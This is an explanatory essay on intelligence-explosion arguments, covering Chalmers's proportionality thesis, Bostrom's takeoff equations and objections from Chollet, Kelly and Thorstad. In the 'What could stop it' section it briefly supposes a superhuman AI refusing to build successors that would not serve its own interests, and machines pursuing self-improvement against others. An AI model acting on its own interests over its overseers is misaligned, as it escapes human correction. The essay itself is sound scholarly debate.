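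The last premise restates Good's argument more carefully. Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, and calls this the proportionality thesis. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, the best machine it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best that people can design. Each later machine is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, and forty-nine such steps multiply intelligence by more than a hundred.

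The thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. Chalmers also restates the argument for any ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability, such as programming, so it doesn't depend on general intelligence. Runaway growth in programming ability would matter to the rest of us if other abilities, such as doing science, rose with it. If they didn't rise directly, systems that were better at programming might still be able to create others that had those abilities.

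The argument depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers accepts that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to scales that fit our ordinary sense of what counts as much more intelligent. No accepted scale covers both people and machines, so the size of a "10 per cent" gain remains rather vague.

### Turing and the average person

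Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is a comparison between Turing and an average person. He argues that the difference in their design abilities is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. He therefore expects a 10 per cent gain in relevant abilities to lead to many intellectual breakthroughs, and so to a gain of well over 10 per cent in the next generation.

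The comparison between Turing and the average person shows that a modest difference in ability can decide whether someone solves a problem at all, but it is weak evidence for a steady ratio of improvement from one generation of machines to the next. If one person produces a design and the other produces none, we can't say how many times better the first design is. Turing and the average person also faced the same problem with the same knowledge available. Each generation of machines would face a harder problem than the last, because earlier generations would already have made the easier improvements, and the hundredth improvement could be much harder than the tenth.

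### What could stop it

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles by where they would interrupt the process. The argument itself would fail if human intelligence were near the upper limit, if people could not build anything smarter than themselves, or if the gains shrank with each generation. He regards shrinking gains as perhaps the most serious of these obstacles. Another possibility is that the ability that grows has little connection with anything else we care about.

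What Chalmers calls defeaters would instead stop people or machines from using abilities they have. Disasters or shortages could do this. Most feedback loops in nature run down for lack of energy or some other resource, though he thinks known energy supplies would last for many generations of machines.

He considers unwillingness the most likely defeater. People might decide not to build such systems, or governments might forbid it. When he raised this possibility at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then probably build it first. A superhuman AI might itself decline to design a successor if it judged that the successor would not serve its interests. One machine that strongly wanted to continue the process would be enough, though other machines already in place might be able to stop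 it.

### Ten per cent at a time

The proportionality thesis concerns the size of each step, not how long it takes. To argue for speed, Chalmers adds that the machines doing the designing will run on much faster hardware than a brain. The table shows how much the pace depends on hardware speed. In it, human designers have an ability of 1 and take two years to design the first machine, and each machine then designs the next.

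| Machine | Ability if each gain is 10% | Ability if gains halve (10%, 5%, 2.5%...) | Years passed if every design takes two years | Years passed if design time falls as ability rises | Years passed if design time halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2nd | 1.21 | 1.16 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 3rd | 1.33 | 1.18 | 6 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 4th | 1.46 | 1.20 | 8 | 7.0 | 3.75 |
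| 5th | 1.61 | 1.21 | 10 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| 10th | 2.59 | 1.21 | 20 | 13.5 | just under 4 |
| 25th | 10.8 | 1.21 | 50 | 20.0 | just under 4 |
| 49th | 107 | 1.21 | 98 | 21.8 | just under 4 |

If every design takes two years, ability grows by about 5 per cent a year and takes almost a century to rise a hundredfold. The proportionality thesis is true in this case, but most people would not call this growth an explosion.

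If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more able than the last and also works 10 per cent faster, growth becomes hyperbolic. Ability doubles after about 11 years, and infinitely many generations fit into 22 years.

The last column follows an argument that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 1996 and later gave up. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of research work. If the researchers are programs running on those computers, each doubling halves the time they need for the next, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. Chalmers combines this with a 10 per cent gain in intelligence per generation. The tenth machine would be only 2.6 times as able as a person, but its hardware would run about a thousand times as fast as the original. To stay on schedule, the 48th machine would have to design and build the 49th in less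 than a millionth of a second. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would end the process, but argues that it could go far beyond human ability first.

If each generation's gain is half the previous one, none of these timetables produces an explosion. Intelligence approaches a limit 21 per cent above the starting point, however many generations follow. Chalmers replies that a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion, which is true for work where speed matters most.

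Shrinking gains don't always impose a ceiling. If they fell more gradually, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original 10 per cent, ability would rise without limit, but it would take about 620 generations to double. Whether that was slow would depend on how long each generation took. People who expect diminishing returns can therefore reasonably disagree about whether there will be an explosion, and they need to say how quickly they expect returns to diminish.

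### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, replaces separate generations with continuous improvement and writes:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. When it is high, a lot of effort produces a small gain. The equation nearly defines recalcitrance, since it can be calculated from optimization power and the rate of progress. The substantive claims are about what would happen to the two quantities once a machine reached human level.

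Bostrom expects the effort that goes into improving a machine to rise. This effort comes from the project's own staff, the rest of the world and the machine itself. A machine that reached human level would attract money and researchers, and as it improved it would contribute more of the work. It reaches what he calls the crossover when it contributes more than everyone else combined. After that, every gain in its ability adds substantially to the effort going into the next gain.

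Recalcitrance is harder to predict. Often people make the easiest improvements first, and the rest get harder, but not always. The edges of a jigsaw puzzle are easy and the middle is hard, and then the last pieces are easy again because so few places remain. Improving human organisations clearly has high recalcitrance, as enormous effort raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. Bostrom gives several reasons why a human-level machine might be easier to improve:

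- **Algorithms.** If a single missing insight had been holding the system back, finding it could carry the machine from below human level to far above it. Progress could also be hidden. A general reasoning component might improve for years without affecting results, because specialised components still gave better answers, and then overtake them.
- **Content.** A machine that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at a computer's speed, could master the Library of Congress within weeks.
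- **Hardware.** Twice the money buys roughly twice the computers, which can run twice as many copies. A program that ran on a personal computer could expand thousands of times for a million dollars.

The case for easy gains from content looks weaker now than it did in 2014. Bostrom imagined an AI that reached human level before it had learned from the internet, but today's language models learn from much of it during training. Hardware also offers less room for easy gains than in his example, because the leading models already run in large data centres. Bostrom allowed for this, noting that a system that began on an expensive supercomputer would be hard to scale up. We can't infer from either point how hard it will be to find better algorithms.

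### When the system improves itself

Suppose that a system uses all its intelligence, I, to improve itself and gets no outside help, so that optimization power equals I. If recalcitrance is a constant, k, then dI/dt = I/k. The solution is I = I₀e^(t/k), where I₀ is the starting intelligence. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69k. Bostrom suggests that in some scenarios the doubling time could be seconds, but this depends on the value of k, which the equation doesn't determine.

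More generally, if recalcitrance is kI^s, where s determines how recalcitrance changes as the system improves, then dI/dt = I^(1−s)/k. This has the same form as Ord's equation, with r = 1 − s.

| When ability doubles, recalcitrance... | Growth is... | If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes... |
|---|---|---|
| halves (s = −1) | hyperbolic | 6 months |
| stays the same (s = 0) | exponential | 1 year |
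| doubles (s = 1) | linear | 2 years |
| quadruples (s = 2) | slower than linear | 4 years |

A system can therefore devote all its resources to improving itself and still improve at a falling percentage rate. Bostrom claims only that the feedback makes takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. The speed of takeoff depends on s, which nobody has measured for a machine at human level.

### Where the 18 months come from

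In Bostrom's hyperbolic model, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The simplest hyperbola that becomes infinite at 18 months takes 9 months to double. Bostrom's model doubles sooner because outside researchers keep working after the crossover.

Before the crossover, people supply a constant effort, c, and the system doubles in ability every 18 months. Bostrom takes this rate from Moore's law, the historical trend in computing power, combined with advances in software. Constant effort that produces exponential growth means that recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. At the crossover the system's own effort has grown to equal c. From then on the total is c + I, and if recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way:

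dI/dt = (c + I)I

Starting the clock at the crossover, where I = c, the time taken to reach any later level is

t = 18 × log₂(2I/(I + c)) months.

Putting I = 2c into this gives 7.5 months, and t approaches 18 months as I grows without limit. A thousandfold increase takes 17.97 months, so the book's figure of 17.9 months is slightly too early. At 17.9 months the system has improved only about 260-fold, and most of the remaining rise happens in the next two days.

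The dates depend a good deal on the assumptions. If the outside researchers stopped work at the crossover, the first doubling would take 13 months and ability would become infinite after 26. If the system contributed nothing and the researchers continued alone, a thousandfold increase in ability would take 15 years. The self-improvement loop therefore shortens 15 years to a year and a half, provided that each doubling of ability continues to halve recalcitrance.

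That condition is the weakest part of the example. Bostrom infers it from past progress under roughly constant effort, but Thorstad points out that the research effort behind Moore's law grew enormously. If effort had doubled every time ability did, recalcitrance would have been constant, and a system improving itself would grow exponentially rather than reaching infinite ability in a finite time. Bostrom offers the example as an illustration and accepts that growth would slow near physical limits. Even with its generous assumptions, the example describes a moderate takeoff, not a fast one. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though a slow one remains possible.

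All these arguments for speed depend on gains in ability continuing to produce comparable gains in the ability to improve AI. Good took this for granted. Solomonoff assumed it when he made progress proportional to the number of researchers, and Bostrom's argument requires that recalcitrance not rise too steeply as machines improve. Chalmers stated the premise openly and called it the most promising place to attack his argument. He later said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who replied to his paper had concentrated on it.

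## The objection that there is no general intelligence to increase

Arguments for a fast takeoff treat intelligence as something a machine has in some amount and can increase by redesigning itself. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, thinks this misdescribes intelligence, including our own. He gave his reasons in November 2017 in an essay called *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky replied a month later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), quoting much of the essay and answering it passage by passage. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit he co-founded.)

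Chollet's argument has five steps:

1. No problem-solving method works well on every possible problem, so intelligence exists only in relation to particular kinds of problem.
2. Human intelligence is specialised for life in a human body and a human environment.
3. It also needs a human upbringing. Children who grow up outside human culture don't develop it.
4. People with extremely high IQs don't gain matching power over the world, so something other than the brain must be holding them back.
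5. Most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our brains, in books, computers, science and other people.

Chollet concludes that an AI could not become vastly more intelligent just by improving its own design, any more than a factory could raise its output just by speeding up the conveyor belt. His objection is mainly to self-improvement and speed, since he accepts that civilisation may eventually build machines more intelligent than any one person. He expects the improvements to keep coming from civilisation as a whole, at the roughly linear pace he sees in science.

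### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The first step relies on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that no method does better than any other when results are averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally. Suppose you have to predict the third flip of a coin from the first two. Three flips can come out in eight ways. Predicting that the third flip will repeat the second is right in four of them, and predicting a change is right in the other four. Any other rule is also right in four, because each pair of opening flips is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another.

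The theorem is true, but it averages over worlds that are mostly unlike ours. If every sequence of coin flips were equally likely, you should still give tails an even chance after a thousand heads in a row. In our world, anyone who saw a thousand heads would conclude that the coin was biased, and they would almost certainly be right. So one method can be better than another at the problems that arise in our world, even though neither is better across all conceivable problems.

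Yudkowsky illustrates this with a series of predictors, each more general than the one before:

- A fixed rule gives heads a 73 per cent chance on every flip. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias, and it never learns anything.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50 per cent and can learn the bias of any coin.
- A person can also notice patterns in the order of the flips.
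- Solomonoff induction, named after the same Ray Solomonoff, considers every pattern that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to shorter programs. No real computer can carry it out.

The table shows the chance of heads that three of these predictors would give for the next flip.

| Predictor | 146 heads in 200 flips | 14 heads in 200 flips | 100 heads in 200 flips | Heads, tails, tails, repeated for 199 flips (tails is next) |
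|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 7% | 50% | 34% |
| A person | about 73% | about 7% | about 50% | close to 0% |

A general method does only slightly worse here than a specialised one. Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 71 per cent after nine heads in twelve flips, so someone who knew the first coin's bias from the start would soon lose their advantage. Yudkowsky concludes, consistently with the theorem, that general intelligence means doing well across a very broad range of the problems our world contains, and that people have more of it than octopuses.

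A better argument for specialisation is that resources are limited. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that a system which divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each, and that training a network on one task can make it worse at another. They expect a system that only folds proteins to be better at it than one that also folds laundry.

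This is a good reason to expect specialists to beat generalists with the same resources. But a superintelligence has to beat people, and its owners could give it far more computing power than a brain has. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system might match a specialist if it sent each job to the right specialised part.

### Bodies and childhoods

Chollet imagines a new human brain inside an octopus at the bottom of the sea to show how closely our intelligence fits our bodies. He doubts the brain would survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands that grab and eyes in a moving head.

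Yudkowsky thinks it is an open question whether the brain's movement system could adapt. It might resemble the fixed rule, which never learns, or Laplace's rule with an inborn bias, which would slow learning but not prevent it. For example, a predictor that began as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails would first estimate the chance of heads at 73 per cent. If the coin actually landed heads 7 per cent of the time, a thousand flips would bring the estimate down to 13 per cent, and it would keep falling.

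People's general ability to learn lets them do things that evolution did not prepare them for, such as driving cars, flying aeroplanes and walking on the Moon. This ability relies on regularities that the Earth and the Moon share, and it would fail in a universe where the past was no guide to the future. So Chollet is right that human intelligence has limits, but these limits are too wide to show that a machine couldn't go well beyond us.

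His evidence about children is weaker. He accepts that there isn't much of it, and children who grew up in the wild also missed food, care and safety, so it's hard to isolate the effect of culture. Yudkowsky agrees that children need other people to develop normally. But the brain's visual system also needs light during childhood, and we don't conclude that the light contains the design for vision. Children nearly always grew up among people, so there was no selection pressure for a mind that could develop alone, and their failure to do so doesn't show that such a mind is impossible. A modern language model also differs from a child raised in the wild because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

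### Why geniuses don't rule the world

Chollet argues that if the brain were the main limit on people, those with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems everyone else thought insoluble and take over the world. He thinks their circumstances limit them instead. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet returned to the theme in an interview with Lex Fridman, published as AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*.

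The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with this part of the essay. He expects software to reach an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is, but says that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone. His example is William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs.

Another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, responded to Chollet by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. They solved problems that had defeated everyone else, so half of Chollet's claim is false, though the other half holds, since none of them came close to taking over the world.

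Yudkowsky replies that even the greatest geniuses differ only slightly from other people. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times as large as average or 10,000 times as fast. It couldn't have contained much new machinery either, because sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population had each part, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complicated abilities are therefore nearly universal, and people differ mostly in the details.

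If that is right, the careers of geniuses show only what small advantages do, and we have no observations of what a huge one would do in a modern society. This undermines Chollet's evidence but doesn't provide any for the opposite view. His observation still supports the more modest claim that intelligence isn't enough for power, because a person also needs time, money and allies. A machine would need them too, although one that could copy itself could get time and allies more easily.

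### One mind against a civilisation

Good's argument compares an ultraintelligent machine with any one person, but Chollet's fifth step points out that no one person can build an AI. Billions of people have contributed to that work over thousands of years, and Chollet sees no reason why one AI should be able to design a better one without similar help.

Yudkowsky answers that this would follow only if no single agent could get much further on a problem than civilisation already has. He offers two counterexamples from board games.

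The first is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many centuries, and no one could have reinvented it alone and then beaten the professionals. Unlike DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, which started from records of human games, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played against itself. Within three days it was far better than any human. So a single system can overtake a large body of human knowledge very quickly, and the best human performance may be far below the limit.

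Go is an unusually favourable case, though. Its rules are fixed and completely known, so a computer can play millions of games without anything from the outside world, and every game ends with a clear result. AlphaGo Zero was also as specialised as Chollet says AI systems are. And since people designed it, it fits his expectation that civilisation will improve AI.

The second example is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and thousands of people on the internet. His opponents discussed the position in an online forum, guided by four strong players, and voted on each move. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine very inefficiently because they can communicate only through slow speech and writing. He concludes that a machine might outdo a thousand people with less than a thousand times one person's processing power.

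This is fair for chess, where everyone works on the same decision and the thousandth opinion adds little. But research is much easier to divide, since one group can design chips while another writes software and a third tests it. Kasparov had also studied the recorded games of earlier masters, so he was using civilisation's knowledge as much as his opponents were. His win shows that a group can be much weaker than the sum of its members, but it doesn't show that one mind could outdo all of science.

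### The chimpanzee question

Yudkowsky's general test for arguments against superhuman intelligence is to ask why they don't also show that humans can't greatly outperform chimpanzees.

Several of Chollet's points fail this test. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to chimpanzees as much as to us. Their minds also fit a particular body and environment, and the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't rule the forest. Chollet suggests that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, and that very intelligent people may be more prone to some mental illnesses. One could use either point to argue that nothing could be much smarter than a chimpanzee, yet humans are.

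The test works less well against the argument about civilisation. Chollet can reply that much of what separates us from chimpanzees is knowledge that we took a very long time to accumulate. People had brains about as large as ours for more than 100,000 years before anyone built a rocket. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore shows that one kind of mind can far surpass another, but not how quickly a better mind produces better results.

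### Is intelligence one thing?

Also in 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly made a different objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He argues that there is no single scale of intelligence for machines to move up. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus from least to most intelligent, because they are good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and he expects many strange new kinds of mind that are different from ours but not superior.

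Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that intelligence has many dimensions. An athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon is clearly the best, even if people disagree about how to compare a javelin throw with a high jump. Similarly, a machine that beat people on every dimension of intelligence would be smarter than people, however many dimensions there were. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, so it doesn't need a single scale.

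Kelly therefore also has to show that no single mind could be superior in every dimension. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will not do any one thing especially well. He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a group can beat people at physical tasks such as lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

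That is reasonable evidence that breadth is harder to engineer than strength in one task. But trade-offs limit what a designer can do with a given budget and level of technology. A modern phone takes worse pictures than today's best dedicated camera, but better ones than most cameras on sale in 2000. Takeoff also may not require one machine that does everything, because a group of specialised machines that could together do all the work of AI research could still improve AI.

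Kelly also asks why human intelligence shouldn't already be at the maximum. Goldfeder and colleagues give a good answer, although they are arguing for something else. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, isn't good at chess, since programmers can now easily write software that plays much better. People are bad at chess because their ancestors never needed to be good at it. Our ancestors didn't need to be good at mathematics or programming either, so we should expect plenty of room for improvement on human ability there too. If human intelligence is highly specialised, that is a reason to think that machines can go far beyond it in the subjects that matter for building AI.

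Kelly's view is a stronger objection to claims about rates of progress, because if intelligence is many separate abilities, there is no single number to double. He asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil told him that AI rises one level at a time, and that each level takes exponentially more computing power and more complex algorithms. Kelly considered this almost the opposite of an explosion. He would be right if each level added about the same amount of useful ability, but neither of them had a way to measure that.

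*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from 2026, keeps the idea of general intelligence while accepting much of what Kelly says. It defines general intelligence as the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings, and argues that reducing this ability to one number requires arbitrary choices. On this view, a machine could have outstanding general intelligence and still make mistakes that few people would make. Chalmers's argument can also work without a single scale, because his restated version doesn't depend on general intelligence.

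### Experiments and other people

Kelly's most persuasive objection concerns science, where the examples from Go and chess are least helpful. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough information. More experiments are needed, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. Physicists who were 1,000 times as smart would still need a particle collider. A simulation can run faster than the process it represents only because it leaves something out, so researchers still have to check it against reality.

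Scientists also depend on each other. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun says that researchers have to publish so that others can challenge their ideas and try to verify their results, because otherwise they can easily fool themselves (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*). He doubts that a handful of people working in secret could ever build superintelligence. A large group of AIs could criticise each other's work much faster than people can. But if they were all copies of one system, they would probably share many blind spots.

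Yudkowsky suggests that a sufficiently intelligent machine could work out how proteins fold and use this to build its own biological machinery. The first part has gone better than sceptics might have expected, as DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures very accurately and saves biologists much slow laboratory work. But AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. Calculation can replace many experiments once earlier experiments have provided enough data.

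As with the speeded-up researcher imagined earlier, the need for experiments would slow a superintelligence much less in mathematics than in biology, because a computer can check a proof much as it can score a game of Go. AI research falls in between, since its experiments run on computers and take less time with more or faster ones.

Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast as normal but who still had to use ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the total gain, so a 50-fold gain requires thinking to take up about 98 per cent of the time that AI research takes now. If waiting for computers took up 10 per cent of the time, progress would be just under 10 times as fast. Yudkowsky expects the researchers to adapt by choosing smaller experiments, which would speed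 up progress further. Even a tenfold gain would contradict Chollet's claim that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

Barak reaches a similar conclusion without relying on superhuman minds, arguing that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large enough and ran fast enough. He also rejects Chollet's claim that science isn't accelerating. Scientists use their discoveries to make better tools, he argues, and quantum physics, for example, led to better computers, which then helped physicists. Barak expects such tools to keep speeding up progress, and he sees no benefit in thinking of them as a new species. If he is right, people can deny that general intelligence exists and still expect rapid technological progress.

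### The dispute since 2025

Chollet's position has become less absolute since his essay. By 2019 he was defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he called human intelligence general "in a limited sense". He also devised ARC-AGI, a test of small visual puzzles whose rules the test-taker must work out from a few examples. In Mindscape's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence*, he argued that large language models would never be truly intelligent, though other kinds of AI might be.

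AI systems then began to solve the first version of his test, and Chollet responded that the test was extremely simple (quoted in Willison 2025). He said a system that failed it had almost no ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, while passing it showed only that this ability was greater than zero. Since 2025 he has expected human-level AI sooner than he used to. This is consistent with his essay, which was about what happens after people build such a machine.

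He still argues that machines have fewer advantages over us than they seem to, because people can get most of the benefits of greater speed and memory from tools such as computers and notebooks. The reply to Deutsch also applies here, since a person still has to absorb whatever the tools produce.

In December 2025 LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people feel general only because they can't see what they are unable to do. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

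Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would perform well in every possible environment. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he said that the brain is approximately a Turing machine (a general-purpose computer), and that such a system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun replied, in a paper with Goldfeder and others, that real brains have little time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

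LeCun has used the optic nerve to show how tiny this fraction is. The nerve has about a million fibres, but even 20 fibres, each either on or off, can form more than a million patterns. The number of ways to sort those patterns into two groups has more than 315,000 digits, and no brain could learn more than a negligible share of them. Yet almost all of these ways of sorting are random, so there is no rule to discover and nobody would have any use for the result. LeCun's calculation therefore has the same weakness as the argument from the no-free-lunch theorem. People do far better on problems that have a pattern and practical importance. As Hassabis pointed out, people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

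The two men disagree more about the meaning of "general" than about what machines will be able to do. LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would eventually be as intelligent as people in every domain. The paper he co-wrote proposes that researchers aim for systems that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. A single system that had learned all of this would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, although the paper predicts that separate specialist systems would do better.

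In January 2026 Hassabis and LeCun also agreed that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said that the systems of the time were "nowhere near" that level. But later in the year he said humanity was standing in the foothills of the singularity, while LeCun said that language models still weren't intelligent, according to The Decoder. LeCun's standard for intelligence was the ability to solve new problems without prior training. AI systems have now proved theorems that no one had proved before, so they can solve at least some new problems, though only after training on an enormous amount of earlier mathematics.

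## The objection that progress slows as it goes on

Thorstad grants that machines may come near the human level of intelligence, but he doubts what he calls the singularity hypothesis. This is the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond the average person. He gives this claim a very low starting probability, so he doesn't think it is enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that a few considerations favour it. He describes obstacles to explosive growth and argues that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't shown that machines would overcome them.

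### Ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easiest fish are caught first, so each remaining one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one, though stricter approval rules may explain part of the fall. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

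Computer chips are the most relevant example. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. But *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would also slow down, because the easy discoveries have already been made. He grants that human researchers slow down partly because they have so much existing knowledge to master, and that machines would master it more easily. He also accepts that falling productivity may not matter much for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. But over many rounds of self-improvement, even a small decline in each round would add up to a large one.

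The usual reply is that research effort could grow faster than ideas become harder to find. The chip figures allow a rough check. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, so each one needed about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before. If the researchers were programs running on the chips, twice the computing power would mean twice as many researchers. Each doubling would then take 14 per cent more work but only 57 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling took two years, all the later ones together would take less than three more years. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version of this argument, which ignored the growing difficulty of the research, computing power became infinite after four years instead of just under five.

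Falling research productivity doesn't prevent an intelligence explosion by itself. The doublings would slow down only if each one took more than twice the effort of the last, and in chip research the increase was far smaller. However, the calculation also favors an explosion by assuming that a thousand programs do a thousand times the work of one and never have to wait for anything. It is also based on chips, and ideas for better AI software may run out much faster.

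### Bottlenecks

Amdahl's law limits how much parallel computing can speed up a task, and the same limit applies to automating research, a point Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose designing a new AI system takes 100 days, and machines can speed up the work that fills 90 of them.

| Speed-up of the 90 days | Total time | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 days | 1.8 times |
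| 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| Without limit | 10 days | 10 times |

Even if machines could speed up nine-tenths of a job without limit, the whole job would get at most ten times faster. The last tenth could be mining materials, building factories or generating electricity. Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight, and he points out that a single step that is hard to speed up is enough to slow the whole job.

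A minimum time for each generation rules out the most extreme timetables, in which an infinite number of improvements fits into a finite time. In Chalmers's example with hardware that doubles in speed every generation, 49 generations pass in just under four years and raise ability about a hundredfold. If a tenth of the original two-year design period cannot be shortened, no generation takes less than 73 days, and the same 49 generations take a little over 13 years. But a hundredfold rise in ability within 14 years would still be extremely fast.

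Bottlenecks also change, because once the other steps are fast, researchers have a strong reason to speed up the slow one or find a way around it. Thorstad answers that fast and sustained self-improvement would require researchers to overcome every major bottleneck, and he expects some to remain.

### More computing power, slightly better results

The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He says anyone who disagrees has to explain what they mean by "intelligence" and why more of it should bring a proportional gain in the ability to design AI.

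Thorstad's main evidence is *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson et al., 2022), a study of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. The computing power used for these tasks has grown by 38 to 145 per cent a year since 1990, depending on the field. Thorstad reads the results as showing that this exponential growth brought only linear gains in performance. Thompson and colleagues stress that computing power accounts for at least half of the improvement. The two readings are compatible, because each unit of computing power has a tiny effect but the number of units has grown enormously.

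Chess and Go are weaker evidence than they look, because a linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Weather forecasting is a better example for Thorstad, because forecasters can measure their errors in ordinary units such as degrees. He asks his opponents for a measure on which performance has risen exponentially. METR's measure, the length of task an AI system can complete, is now an obvious candidate, though people can dispute whether it tracks intelligence.

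Even if Thorstad is right that each machine gets smarter slowly, twice as many chips can still run twice as many machines, which is all that Solomonoff's explosion requires. Poor returns on computing power would therefore hinder a quality superintelligence more than a collective one.

### The case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when returns were likely to be highest. A sceptic can accept all of Chalmers's claims about Turing and still expect returns to fall later.

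He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him, yet they were much less able to design a computer. If Chalmers based the argument on design skill alone, he would have to say that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person, when Turing's record suggests he was far better. Chalmers would also need Turing's machines to have had some design skill of their own. This objection weakens the example more than the theory, because AI companies can try to improve design skill directly.

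Thorstad accepts that some of the easy improvements Bostrom described, such as more reading and more hardware, could well happen, but he denies that together they would produce an intelligence explosion. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that "this knowledge has only taken us so far". (But no one person has read it all, so we don't know what a mind that had could do.) He thinks Bostrom's suggestions about hidden progress and a single missing insight only restate the hope for an explosion, without giving evidence for it.

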